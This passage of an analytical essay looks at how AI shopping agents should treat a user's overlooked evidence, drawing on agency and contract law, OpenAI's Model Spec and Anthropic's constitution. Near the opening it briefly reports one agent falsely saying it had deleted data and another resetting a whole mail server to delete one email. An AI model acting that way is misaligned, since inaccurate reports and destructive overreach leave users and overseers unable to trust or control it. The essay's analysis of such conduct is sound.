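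- Disclosure presupposes that the agent knows what it knows. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory when they were still in the conversation it was working from.
- Care presupposes a professional standard and the reliability to meet it. Another agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete a single email.
- Obedience presupposes that the agent can follow clear instructions and tell who is giving them. Models miss instructions in long tasks, and impostors can fool them.

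Human agents also have incomes and reputations to lose, which gives them a reason to check their work and to consult the principal when unsure. Someone has to build that caution into an AI agent beforehand.

This is a good argument against treating AI agents as legal agents, which Desai and Riedl also oppose. It is weaker against their proposal, because engineers can aim at a standard that no product yet meets. Passing on the letter also takes much less self-knowledge than reporting accurately on one's own memory. The agent has to notice that a document bears on the purchase and then show it to Maya. The tests of flawed requests suggest that models often miss such things, though the newest ones are better at heeding clear signs of trouble.

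The lack of accountability is harder to fix through engineering. If a human shopper reads the letter, says nothing and buys the filter, Maya may be able to recover her loss from the shopper, but an AI agent has no money to pay her. Cheong and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply agents. For some kinds of harm, a company might have to pay even if it wasn't at fault. For others, a company that controls the evidence might have to show that it wasn't to blame.

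### When a bad deal is still binding

A deal can bind Maya without benefiting her. When a human agent acts within her authority, the principal bears the consequences, even of decisions the principal wouldn't have made. Desai and Riedl explain that this is because nobody could safely do business with an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the imprudent ones.

A principal may have to honor a deal that breaks her instructions. Under section 2.03, a human agent can bind her if her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority. So if Maya's human shopper paid $210 for the filter, Maya might have to go through with the purchase and recover the extra $10 from the shopper.

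Users probably can't escape a contract just because software made it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. Desai and Riedl also discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline lost after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

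Maya might instead try to cancel the purchase because she was mistaken about her water. US law allows this only in limited circumstances, which the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets out. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the exchange materially worse for her, and she must not have taken the risk of being wrong. In addition, either the seller must have caused the mistake or had reason to know about it, or enforcing the contract would have to be unconscionable, which roughly means shockingly unfair.

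A court would probably not let Maya cancel the purchase. The seller sold her a working filter at an ordinary price and had no reason to know anything about her pipes. She was only 90% sure her water contained lead, and she bought the filter without testing it, so the court could well conclude she took the risk. The rule also seems sensible. If every buyer in her position could cancel on learning there was no lead, a seller with a thousand such customers could expect to take back about 950 filters.

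Her case would be stronger if the seller had caused her mistake, for example by falsely telling her that the town's water was contaminated. It would also be stronger if her agent had told the seller why she wanted the filter and the seller knew about the new pipes. An agent that reveals its principal's reasons may weaken her bargaining position but can also make it harder for the seller to profit from her error.

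In contract law, a mistake is a belief that doesn't match the facts, whereas the corrected surplus depends on the evidence for the belief. If Maya's water turns out to contain lead, she was right and has no grounds to complain in court, however little evidence she had. If nobody ever tests the water, she can't easily prove that she was wrong. The corrected surplus is −$110 in both cases.

Courts generally treat a principal as knowing what her human agent knows, if it matters to the agent's job, and this could also count against Maya. If a human shopper had read the letter, she might struggle to persuade a court that she was mistaken, though she could still bring a claim against the shopper for keeping quiet. If courts extended this rule to AI agents without making anyone responsible for the agent's silence, she would be worse off than with a human shopper. In practice, she would do better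 to use the seller's returns policy than to go to court.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Since agency law doesn't tell Maya's AI agent what to do, much depends on the rules its developer has chosen. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

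The word "ordinarily" leaves room for cases like Maya's. Her instruction is a clear sign that she wants safe water, but once the agent has read the letter, the instruction is a poor guide to what a filter would be worth to her. OpenAI distinguishes faithfulness from literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the document in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model can take into account the person's earlier request for predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets them correct it.

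The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on Maya. OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think again. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model shouldn't treat a prediction that she would change her mind as if she had already done so. As thezvi reads the document, a model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it.

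Maya's agent should therefore show her the letter and leave the choice to her. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model can see an old order confirmation in which she mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI likewise wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note before ordering, and counts ordering without comment as a bad response.

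It also counts adding the note without asking as a bad response, but this is a weaker guide to Maya's case. The objection is that the model would share the diner's health information with a new restaurant without her permission, whereas showing Maya her own letter reveals nothing to anyone else. The diner also presumably knows about her allergy, so the model would be reminding her of it, while Maya would be learning something new.

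People sometimes want an agent to hold them to an earlier decision. Under the Model Spec, a user can tell her agent not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the agent should remind her of the rule, but order the cake if she says she still wants it. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. If Maya had told her agent never to buy health products that the evidence doesn't support, she could also cancel that rule whenever she liked. Letting her cancel it respects her latest decision, but makes the rule less useful if she set it because she doesn't trust her later decisions.

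OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that the company doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Telling shoppers facts about their pipes doesn't raise this worry, but judging what is good for individual shoppers does to a lesser extent, since one company's opinions about sensible purchases could affect millions of people.

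### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's rules for its general-access Claude models rely more on judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, say that helpfulness isn't "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They list five things that Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task, which apply to Maya's purchase roughly as follows:

| Consideration | What Claude should look for | In Maya's case |
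|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What she is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A filter for up to $200 |
| Final goals | The deeper aim behind the request | Safe water |
| Background desiderata | Standards she may not think to mention | A filter that fits her tap |
| Autonomy | Her right to decide matters within her own life | How to spend her own money |
| Well-being | Her long-term flourishing | Her health, savings and peace of mind |

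Their examples come from programming but are easy to adapt. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out but doesn't have to fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still try to fix it that way. By the same reasoning, Claude should tell Maya that her final goal may not require a filter, then buy one if she still wants it.

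Askell and colleagues also want Claude to volunteer helpful information if it reasonably concludes that the person would want it. This is close to the test in section 8.11 of the Restatement, and Maya's letter passes both. Claude can also refuse a task without giving reasons, but it should say that it isn't helping. So it could decline to buy the filter, but it couldn't pretend to look for one while letting the offer lapse.

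The constitution uses the phrase "endorse on reflection" narrowly, to describe acceptable forms of reliance on Claude. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills may not be. Applied to shopping, the test is whether Maya would, on reflection, be content to leave her purchases to Claude. It doesn't require Claude to buy whatever a more reflective Maya would choose. OpenAI applies reflection to individual requests, as in the angry email, but only as a reason to raise the matter with the user.

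Anthropic more explicitly tells a model to weigh the user's well-being, while OpenAI more explicitly says a model mustn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The difference may matter little for Maya, because Anthropic also tells Claude not to be paternalistic and to respect people's right to make their own decisions. It could matter more for someone whose purchases were gradually harming her, such as a lonely person who spends her savings on collectibles. Claude would have a clearer reason to raise the pattern with her, even if she had made no factual mistake about any purchase.

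### What the developers leave open

A business can also give an agent instructions. Suppose a shop that sells filters uses Claude as a shopping assistant and tells it not to discuss local water quality. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's restrictions when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. In their example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, probably to avoid seeming to predict delays. The shop might have an equally innocent reason, such as not wanting to give health advice. But Claude shouldn't withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests, and on the evidence Maya would still lose $110. Claude would have to judge whether that loss justifies breaking the restriction. At the least, it should tell her there is something it can't help with, so she can look elsewhere.

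Desai and Riedl see a similar problem in an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025. In one of its examples, a store tells its assistant to steer customers toward the store's own products, and OpenAI approves when the assistant does so. Desai and Riedl argue that such an assistant would legally be the store's agent, not the customer's. That seems right, and the steering is perhaps acceptable if the customer knows whose assistant it is. It would be much less acceptable from an agent she had chosen to shop for her.

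The two documents also leave open what an agent should do when Maya doesn't reply. OpenAI wants a model to ask about the allergy before ordering, but that example doesn't cover a user who is asleep when an offer is about to expire. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, but they don't say how much money must be at stake before Claude needs to ask. The developers also don't specify how sure an agent must be that the letter is right.

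Neither developer offers a way to measure whether Maya gained. Someone at either company could follow its published principles and still score shopping agents by stated surplus, which gives an agent no credit for showing her the letter. Training agents on that score could weaken the behavior the principles describe.

Finally, these documents describe the developers' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. If Maya's agent reads the letter and buys the filter without saying anything to her, she can point to the passage it failed to follow, but that passage doesn't entitle her to a refund.
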